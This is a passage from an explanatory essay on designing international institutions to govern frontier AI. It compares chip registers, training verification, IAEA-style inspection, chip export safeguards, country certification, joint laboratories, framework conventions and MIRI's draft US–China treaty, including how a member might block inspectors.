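He acknowledges that states still have formidable powers. American export controls have limited who can buy advanced chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration also restricted exports of some advanced models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone copying the model would need. The Trump administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, but kept controls on advanced chips. The new government still had the power to impose such controls but chose to use it differently. Governments can also deny companies the electricity, land and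 customers they need.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) shows that private ownership does not entirely prevent inspection. Its members must pass laws that bind companies on their territory, and its inspectors visit private chemical plants every year. Chemical manufacturers helped design these inspections and mostly supported them. AI companies might accept something similar if it applied equally to their rivals. But an inspectorate would still depend on each company's home government, and a government hoping to win the AI race might protect a company from inspectors as readily as it would protect a military laboratory.

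Inspectors may also need to watch what governments do with AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, clashed with the US defence department over his request that it not use the company's model for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. A body that had access to companies only through governments would struggle to check a use that a government wanted to keep secret.

### What an AI inspectorate would have to observe

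To enforce a limit on dangerous systems, inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips are and whether anyone is using them for a large training run. They would also need to know what the resulting model can do, whether its developer is already using it internally, and whether the model released is the one inspectors tested.

Chips are the easiest of these to count. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which has a co-author from the campaign group PauseAI, proposes a worldwide register that would follow advanced chips from the factory to their users, along with identity checks on buyers. The system is meant to be able to halt dangerous training altogether. With a good register, inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If 1 percent of the registered chips were doing forbidden work and inspectors could recognise it,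 a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them. But a chip missing from the register could never be in the sample. Inspectors would then have the same problem as in Iraq, where they carefully checked the declared material while the secret programme was elsewhere.

Measuring what the chips do is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty technical methods by how close they are to use. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, and power meters can reveal a large computing site. Software that analyses such records has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy in tests under cooperative conditions, but nobody has systematically tested it against a developer that disguises its work. Nor has anyone published how often other heavy computing, such as climate simulation,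 would be mistaken for AI training on the basis of power readings alone.

A developer could also make a large training run harder to detect by dividing it among cloud companies. The EU applies stricter rules to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach that threshold in about 29 days. If the developer split the run equally among four companies, each would see only a quarter of the total. An inspectorate would need records from all four companies, which might be in different countries.

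Meters inside the chips could solve part of this problem by counting operations wherever the chips are. Some advanced chips already have counters, but their makers designed them to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them through the chip's software. Ansari cites an estimate that leading manufacturers would need eighteen months to four years to develop a secure version, and another four years to distribute it widely enough. A programme that began at the end of 2026 might therefore be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari's main conclusion is that the methods a treaty would need most are the least developed.

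These tools don't have to be perfect. Ansari recommends a standard like the IAEA's, whose seals show that somebody has opened a container but do not stop a determined state from opening it. For AI, a broken meter could trigger an inspection. That would work only if inspectors had the right to visit and the accused government could not delay them for months.

As training methods improve, a fixed threshold also gradually stops covering what it was meant to cover. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts revise it regularly, using tests of what models can do. The inspectorate would then need its own specialists to run those tests.

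It would also need considerable computing power. Under one proposal, called proof of training, a developer would save copies of a model at intervals and record the training data. Inspectors could then repeat a few stretches of the training and check whether they got the same results. With a thousand of the chips in the example, repeating 1 percent of a run of 10^25 operations would take about three days. Repeating the same share of a run a hundred times larger would take most of a year.

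Such checks would also expose the developer's most valuable secrets. According to Hatz, Ding found that when the United States cooperated with Russia and China on nuclear safety, sharing the more complex technologies required a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. An inspector who can confirm how a company trained its model has learned much of how to train a similar one. Secure rooms and equipment that reports only whether a developer followed the rules might reduce this risk, but both the American and Chinese governments would have to trust whoever built them.

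### Whether members got what they wanted

One defence of international organisations is that many of them do what their members want. On this view, states that give a treaty four staff members don't want inspections, even if their speeches praise verification. In a related argument, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom found in 1996 that states often comply with agreements because the agreements ask for little more than the states would have done anyway. Good compliance may therefore be weak evidence that an agreement solved the problem.

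The defence explains the biological weapons unit well but only partly explains Srebrenica. The governments that chose the light option wanted to do something for Bosnia without fighting a war there, and for two years they got that, but none of them wanted the massacre that followed. The defence also assumes that members want the same thing, whereas most WTO members wanted to keep their court of appeal and one state prevented them.

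There is good evidence that some organisations achieve a lot. Virginia Page Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) compared civil wars with and without peacekeepers after a ceasefire. Peacekeepers tended to go where peace was most fragile, and after accounting for this, Fortna found that their presence cut the risk of renewed war by more than half. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2013) found that missions with more troops and police were followed by fewer killings of civilians, which also supports the commander's request for 34,000 troops.

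Other organisations survive without doing much. Julia Gray (2018) classified only about half of the international economic organisations she examined as fully alive. Nearly four in ten she called "zombies", which still held meetings and employed staff but made little progress towards their goals. Governments find it easier to leave such a body alone than to close it, so an AI organisation's survival would be poor evidence that it was working.

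In a 2017 article, Ranjit Lall compared more than fifty international organisations and found that those whose staff could set priorities and make decisions without interference from governments performed better. Formal guarantees of independence were a poor predictor of whether staff had this freedom in practice. Staff were more likely to have it if their work was hard for governments to monitor and if they had close working partnerships with outside groups, such as charities and companies, that could help protect them from political pressure. The pattern might not hold for a body that restricts powerful states, since most of the organisations in the study had less threatening tasks. An AI inspectorate would also have trouble finding such partners, because the outside groups with the most expertise and computing power to offer are the AI companies it would have to inspect.

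## How the proposed designs for an AI body meet these obstacles

Anyone designing a global AI body has to decide which states it needs as members, what it could still do without them, whether it could overrule a powerful member, and where it would get its money, staff and access to developers. The table compares six designs on these points.

| Design | Who must join, and why they might | If some refuse | Deciding against a powerful member | Means |
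|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency on the nuclear model | States with frontier developers, to check on rivals | It covers only its members' developers | It can publish findings but can't impose penalties | Few at first; members control access |
| Chips in exchange for safeguards | The few producers of advanced chips; others join to buy them | It still works if the producers stay together | Unlikely against a key producer | Strong for new chips, weaker for old ones |
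| Certification of countries | Large markets; others join to keep selling there | It still works if the remaining markets are large enough | Possible on paper, unlikely in practice | A small staff that relies on national regulators |
| Joint research laboratory | A few rich states, to share results | Research continues | Rarely necessary | Money and computing power; access to models is doubtful |
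| Framework convention with protocols | As many states as possible, because joining costs little | Willing states can still adopt protocols | Only if a protocol allows majority votes | Almost none before the first protocol |
| US–China agreement that others join | The United States and China, to stop each other racing | It fails without either; without others it gains time | No, because both have a veto | Strong on paper |

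### An inspection agency on the nuclear model

In 2023 several companies, academics and public figures, including Guterres, called for an AI version of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency. Belfield describes how one could develop in five steps. National AI safety institutes first test the newest models. They then share their data and agree on the best way to run each test. Next, governments adopt these methods as common safeguards at AI summits. In the fourth step, the new agency checks whether developers have published what they promised and compares their claims with the institutes' findings. Its inspectors enter the largest data centres only in the last step, perhaps to check randomly chosen chips for tampering.

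Like the IAEA, which has 178 members, the agency would also help its members use the technology, which gives states without frontier developers a reason to join. States with frontier developers would join mainly to make sure that rivals follow the same rules, so an agency without China would offer them much less. Belfield nevertheless thinks an agency of American allies is more likely, because Washington and Beijing are hostile to each other, China objects to chip export controls, and the West fears espionage. Inspections would then cover developers in allied countries but not their main foreign competitors.

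Critics of the nuclear analogy object that the leading states agreed on the danger of nuclear technology in 1957 but do not agree on the danger of AI. Belfield replies that the institutes' tests will supply the missing evidence. That evidence, like the UN panel's reports, would matter mainly to governments still uncertain about the risks.

Belfield's plan would also take a long time. The IAEA adopted its model agreement on inspections about thirteen years after its founding. At that pace, an AI agency founded in 2027 would have one around 2040. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, he could expect the summits to produce shared safeguards. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 produced no concrete commitment to regulate, so the third step has stalled.

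The IAEA's board has 35 members and decides most questions by simple majority, so a similar AI board could find the United States or China in breach by 18 votes to 17. That country could still veto binding sanctions in the Security Council.

### Chips in exchange for safeguards

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which the most advanced chips would be sold only to countries with certified AI regulation. This would give the inspection agency something to withhold. He took the idea from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members may export nuclear material only to states that accept IAEA safeguards.

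The members would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its sales in a register. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start: the chip designer Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, and Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would make random checks, and if a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be responsible. Later chips could include features that confirm their location or prevent buyers from linking them into large clusters. Members would wait until this system worked before refusing sales to countries that did not comply.

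Five producers could run the scheme: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Other countries would have a reason to join because advanced chips go out of date within a few years, so a country can't stockpile enough to stay competitive. This avoids the free rider problem better than most designs, because a country that stayed out might benefit from the members' caution but would not get their chips.

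Taiwan's membership would be awkward, since most states do not recognise its government. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a draft treaty, suggests copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

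The arrangement gives the producers power over their customers but leaves the producers themselves largely unchecked. If an American developer broke the safeguards, the Netherlands could in theory withhold the machines that make advanced chips, and Taiwan could withhold the chips. But both rely on the United States for their security and would be reluctant to do so.

Belfield admits that the agreement could seem as unfair as the NPT, which lets some states keep a dangerous capability that it denies to others. He thinks large buyers without effective AI regulation, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent it. The agreement would also give countries a stronger reason to smuggle chips or make their own. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for China's World Internet Conference, argues that technology controls have not effectively stopped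 AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. Belfield answers that the controls already exist and that his agreement would at least set out how China could get them lifted. That is an improvement only if Washington would sell China the chips once it complied.

### Certifying countries

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than inspect companies. The organisation would set minimum standards for regulating civilian AI and check whether each country had adequate laws and enforced them. If a country failed, members would ban imports of its goods made with AI and stop selling it chips and other inputs. Military AI would remain outside the system.

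The organisation could be small, because national regulators would deal with the companies and customs officers would enforce the bans. Its members would need to include enough large markets to make exclusion costly, as in the trade clubs described earlier. Belfield sees the difference between this organisation and his own agency as one of degree, since either could do some of the other's work.

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, works in a similar way. Experts from other countries review a country's laws and how well its government applies them. If the results are poor enough, the task force can put the country on a public list, and foreign banks then examine its transactions more closely, which makes business slower and more expensive. The United States and China are both members.

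The task force has acted against its own members, listing Turkey in 2021 and removing it in 2024 after reforms. The United States received the lowest possible rating in 2016 for failing to record who really owns companies, but was never listed. It had scored well in many other areas, so this was not necessarily favouritism. Still, listing would hurt the United States less than Turkey, because Turkish banks need dollars and foreign banks can't easily avoid the United States. An AI organisation would face the same imbalance if it refused to certify the country that supplies most of the world's frontier models.

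No state has founded the organisation Trager proposed. The Biden administration's short-lived export rule of January 2025 came closest in one respect, because it divided the world into three groups and let 18 partners buy advanced chips with few limits. But American officials chose those partners largely by their relations with Washington, without an international audit of their AI laws. Macron's proposed condition on market access would supply the sanction, but it lacks a body to decide who has complied.

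### A joint laboratory

The safety laboratory that *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes would avoid most of these quarrels because it wouldn't have to control anyone. If some states refused to help pay for it, the others could go ahead with a smaller budget, and even those that refused could use its published results.

The laboratory would depend on developers for models to study, and they might not grant it enough access. It could also hire away people who work on safety at those companies, where they can influence a model before its release. Whether moving them to the laboratory would be worthwhile depends partly on how much of their work the companies would otherwise have kept secret.

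Fusion research shows that rivals can share a laboratory. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States agreed in 2006 to build the ITER reactor in France. Each supplies parts and gets access to the results. The United States had left during the design stage in the late 1990s and returned in 2003, and the others continued without it. But ITER is many years late, partly because so many countries build its parts, and none of its members expects fusion to give it a military lead soon. Governments would probably be less willing to share a discovery that made AI both safer and more capable.

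Under some proposals, a joint project would build frontier models itself. Belfield suggests a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, which would begin with a pilot project and eventually absorb the members' separate frontier projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. He thinks this could be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to companies or single states. But it would be far more expensive than a safety laboratory, since he expects the largest training runs around 2030 to require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. China could also see the project as a rival it has to beat.

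### A framework convention with later protocols

States often begin with a treaty with almost no firm obligations. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, they promised to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but set no limits on any chemical. The Montreal Protocol added limits two years later. The climate convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol in the same way. Each protocol is a separate treaty, so a state can accept the convention without accepting every later protocol.

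An AI convention might start by requiring its members to exchange information and meet yearly. A first protocol could require states to report serious incidents, a second could set common tests, and a third could limit dangerous training. A government that wanted only incident reports could stop after the first. The third could take effect only once both the United States and China had ratified it, so that neither would have to accept the limits without the other.

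This design makes the early steps easy and leaves the hardest bargaining for later. The yearly meetings may help by building trust and producing evidence, as they did for ozone, but they may also continue for decades without leading to a strong protocol. In the climate talks, states never agreed on a voting rule for important decisions, so they generally need consensus, and a few determined governments can delay the rest.

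The Montreal Protocol has a better rule, which lets members vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. The vote needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The change binds every member, including those that voted against it, without new ratification. In practice members have always reached consensus, but the possibility of a vote discourages obstruction. A similar rule would suit AI, where limits on training may need to change every year.

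A treaty of this general type already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed it under President Biden. The convention exempts activities that protect national security and gives governments a good deal of choice in how they treat private companies. Those exceptions made it easier to sign, but they cover much of what an AI inspectorate would want to inspect.

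### A US–China agreement that others join later

The most detailed recent draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone if developers built it with present methods. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people at every mental task. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had the same aim. It proposed a worldwide moratorium and borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues' draft for MIRI instead begins with the United States and China alone.

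An Executive Council, initially made up of those two countries, would run the agreement. Acting only by consensus, it would set the budget and appoint the director-general of a technical body that tracks chips and monitors training. Either member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an urgent case the director-general could change the limits on training immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other states could join the agreement without getting a seat on the council.

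The draft bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's stricter rules begin. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, used about twenty times the draft's limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Anyone with a cluster equivalent to more than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would have to move it to a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

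Sixteen of these chips running at full speed would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, which makes a secret run on one small cluster impractical. Better training methods would change that. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, after three years the same result would take one twenty-seventh of the operations, and the small cluster could finish in about 27 days. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient chips and training methods, although its drafters concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

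The drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A two-country agreement would therefore gain time even if no other state joined. The drafters expect nearly all other states to join eventually, either for security and access to AI infrastructure or because of sanctions.

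The technical body would be better equipped than most international organisations, with inspectors at monitored sites and reports from American and Chinese intelligence. But only council members would pay for it, and with two members, either could cripple it by withholding its share. The United States has often paid its UN dues late.

The larger difficulty is getting both countries to sign. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is worried enough about superintelligence to accept a halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests smaller steps first. The two governments would promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels and tell each other about major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The alert channel the two governments announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second step. Guerreschi, who leads a coalition campaigning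 for a treaty inspired by the Baruch Plan, hopes to speed up the process by persuading about a dozen people who could influence Trump.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the online draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that its drafters are not policymakers or experts in international law. They expect real negotiators to divide its contents among several agreements. Even so, the draft is specific enough to show what would happen if a member broke it.

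### A member refuses inspectors

Suppose a mid-sized country has joined MIRI's agreement but has no seat on the council. American satellites detect unusual heat from a warehouse there that is not on the register of monitored sites. The United States asks for a challenge inspection (a short-notice inspection of a suspected site), and China agrees. The country has 24 hours to open the warehouse. Meanwhile, officials from other members may watch the site and search vehicles that leave.

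If the country refuses, the dispute procedure gives it five days to answer an inquiry. The council then decides by consensus whether the country has violated the agreement. The council can order more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. The United States would be both the accuser and one of the two parties deciding the case, and the accused country would have no vote.

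If the council or any member has credible evidence that the country is trying to build superintelligence, members may also act themselves. The draft makes such evidence easier to find because it treats all unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Members could freeze assets, restrict trade and deny visas. As a last resort or in an emergency, MIRI would allow a narrow cyber or military attack on the facility. The attackers would have to publicly explain their reasons, limit harm to others and stop once the forbidden work stopped. The council would later review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

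Now suppose the warehouse is in China. The United States asks for the same inspection, but the council can approve it only if China agrees, and China votes no. This does not break the rule on granting access within 24 hours, because that rule applies only after the council has approved an inspection. A formal finding that China violated some other part of the agreement would also need China's vote.

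MIRI's draft cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as the model for these inspections but reverses its voting rule, under which an inspection proceeds unless 31 of the council's 41 members vote to stop it. The draft could follow the convention by letting an inspection proceed unless both members of its own council objected. Either government could then inspect the other, and the draft already limits abuse by allowing at most twenty challenge inspections a year in any country. However, Washington and Beijing might find a treaty with this rule much harder to sign.

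The United States could still respond to China's veto. Its inspectors could withhold approval from every Chinese training run above 10^22 operations, since each run needs a signature from both sides. It could also publish its satellite images, impose its own sanctions or leave the agreement. Leaving requires a year's notice, during which the technical body would try to ensure that the departing state could not later build superintelligence. The draft might permit an American attack on a Chinese data centre if the evidence were strong enough, but the threat would not be very credible because an attack could start a war between nuclear powers.

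Blocking the inspection helps a cheating state mainly by delaying discovery. In the two-state game described earlier, the other side discovers cheating after one round, so a state gains nothing by cheating if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. If discovery takes four rounds, the state has to value each round at least 76 percent as much. The delay might therefore lead an impatient government to cheat when it would otherwise have complied.

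### One central body or several

States could give inspection, standards, research and emergency alerts to a single organisation or divide them among several. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp examined this choice in 2020 through the history of trade, environmental and security institutions. They thought a well-designed central body could have more political weight and coordinate policy better than many separate bodies, but warned that a badly designed one could be worse, because states would find it hard to replace.

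They also worried about speed. In 1947 about twenty countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts averaging 26 percent, while the 125 parties to the Uruguay Round took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 percent. A large central body might be just as slow to write rules for AI. It can adapt more quickly if its members let officials change technical details. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that the EU lets the European Commission update the threshold for large training runs without full parliamentary approval. But officials with that freedom could also set limits that members dislike.

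When several bodies deal with the same subject, governments can take each issue to the one that suits them best, which political scientists call forum shopping. In the 1980s rich countries moved negotiations on patents and copyright from the UN's intellectual property agency, where developing countries had a majority, into world trade talks, where they could offer market access in return for stricter rules. They got an agreement in 1994. An AI developer's home government could similarly ignore a strict safety body and point to its membership of a lenient one. A central body would make this harder, as long as the government could not leave it.

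Several bodies may be more resilient than one. If three could each do the same job, and each had a 20 percent chance of being paralysed in a given year, the chance of all three being paralysed that year would be 0.8 percent. This assumes that they fail independently, but one powerful government can weaken many bodies at once, as Trump did when he ordered the US to withdraw from 66 international organisations.

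Dividing the work among several bodies would harm inspection most. A developer that can split a training run among cloud companies could also split it between two inspectorates that don't share records. Scientific assessment would benefit from the division, because two independent panels can find each other's mistakes. A central register of chips combined with several sources of research would be a sensible compromise.

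Having more bodies does not guarantee that more people are heard. In July 2026 the UN launched an AI for Good Global Commission, whose more than forty members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Critics objected in an open letter that it had no members from civil society or universities (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Spreading the work across many forums also gives large governments an advantage, because small countries struggle to send experts to every meeting.

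Roberts and colleagues prefer to strengthen existing institutions and the links between them. They think this is more realistic than creating a powerful new body while the leading states compete over AI, and easier to adapt as the technology changes. Maas's 2025 book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, considers how AI may also change international law and the way institutions work. On that view, a design that suits today's developers could fail within a few years, which is a reason to make any institution easy to revise. But easy revision also gives governments that dislike inspections more chances to try to weaken them.

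### Universal or small membership

Under MIRI's draft, 191 of the UN's 193 members would have no vote on the limits, the inspections or the budget unless the council admitted them. The council could invite some states to join its discussions, but not to vote. Nonvoting states might lose access to useful AI because of a danger they did little to create. If the limits failed, their people would face the same catastrophe as Americans and Chinese. It is hard to justify asking them to accept both risks without a vote.

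*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* favours a system centred on the UN for similar reasons. It argues that AI's effects cross borders and that no country can escape them by regulating alone. Broad participation could also make inspections easier. A developer could try to hide chips in any country, so inspectors may one day need the cooperation of states that have no AI industry now. Governments that helped write the rules are more likely to let inspectors in.

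Universal membership makes agreement much harder. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said in July 2026 that agreement among all 193 members was "almost impossible". Each additional state brings its own demands, some of which have little to do with frontier models. Supporters of starting small can also argue that the world benefits if the two countries with most of the computing power stop racing, even if no other country voted on the deal.

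A small group of countries can also start without the United States and China. In September 2026, 20 countries and the European Union called on UN members to explore a new international institution for AI. They also asked developers to test systems before release and give independent evaluators access, according to The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*. Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore supported the statement, but the United States, China and India did not sign. Such a group is more varied than a pair of superpowers and could develop common tests, but it could not stop the training runs that most worry its members.

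The history of the NPT suggests that a treaty can start with two powers and become fairer as others join the talks. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967. States without nuclear weapons then won changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament and an initial term of 25 years instead of an unlimited one. Many of the treaty's roughly 190 parties complain that the nuclear powers have not kept the disarmament promise, which the other parties have no way to enforce. Countries that join an AI agreement late would therefore benefit from seeking voting rights in addition to promises.

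Countries that join the Antarctic Treaty, which twelve states signed in 1959, can gain a vote by doing substantial research in Antarctica. Twenty-nine of the treaty's nearly sixty members now have a vote. An AI body could similarly offer votes to states that host monitored data centres, supply inspectors or run a safety institute, though the poorest countries would need help to qualify.

A voting rule like the Montreal Protocol's would require one majority among states with frontier developers and another among the rest, which could protect both groups. But if only the United States and China counted as states with frontier developers, a majority of that group would require both, so each would have a veto. The rule would limit their power only if enough other countries joined their group, or if negotiators defined the group more broadly from the start, for example by including the countries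 that make AI chips.
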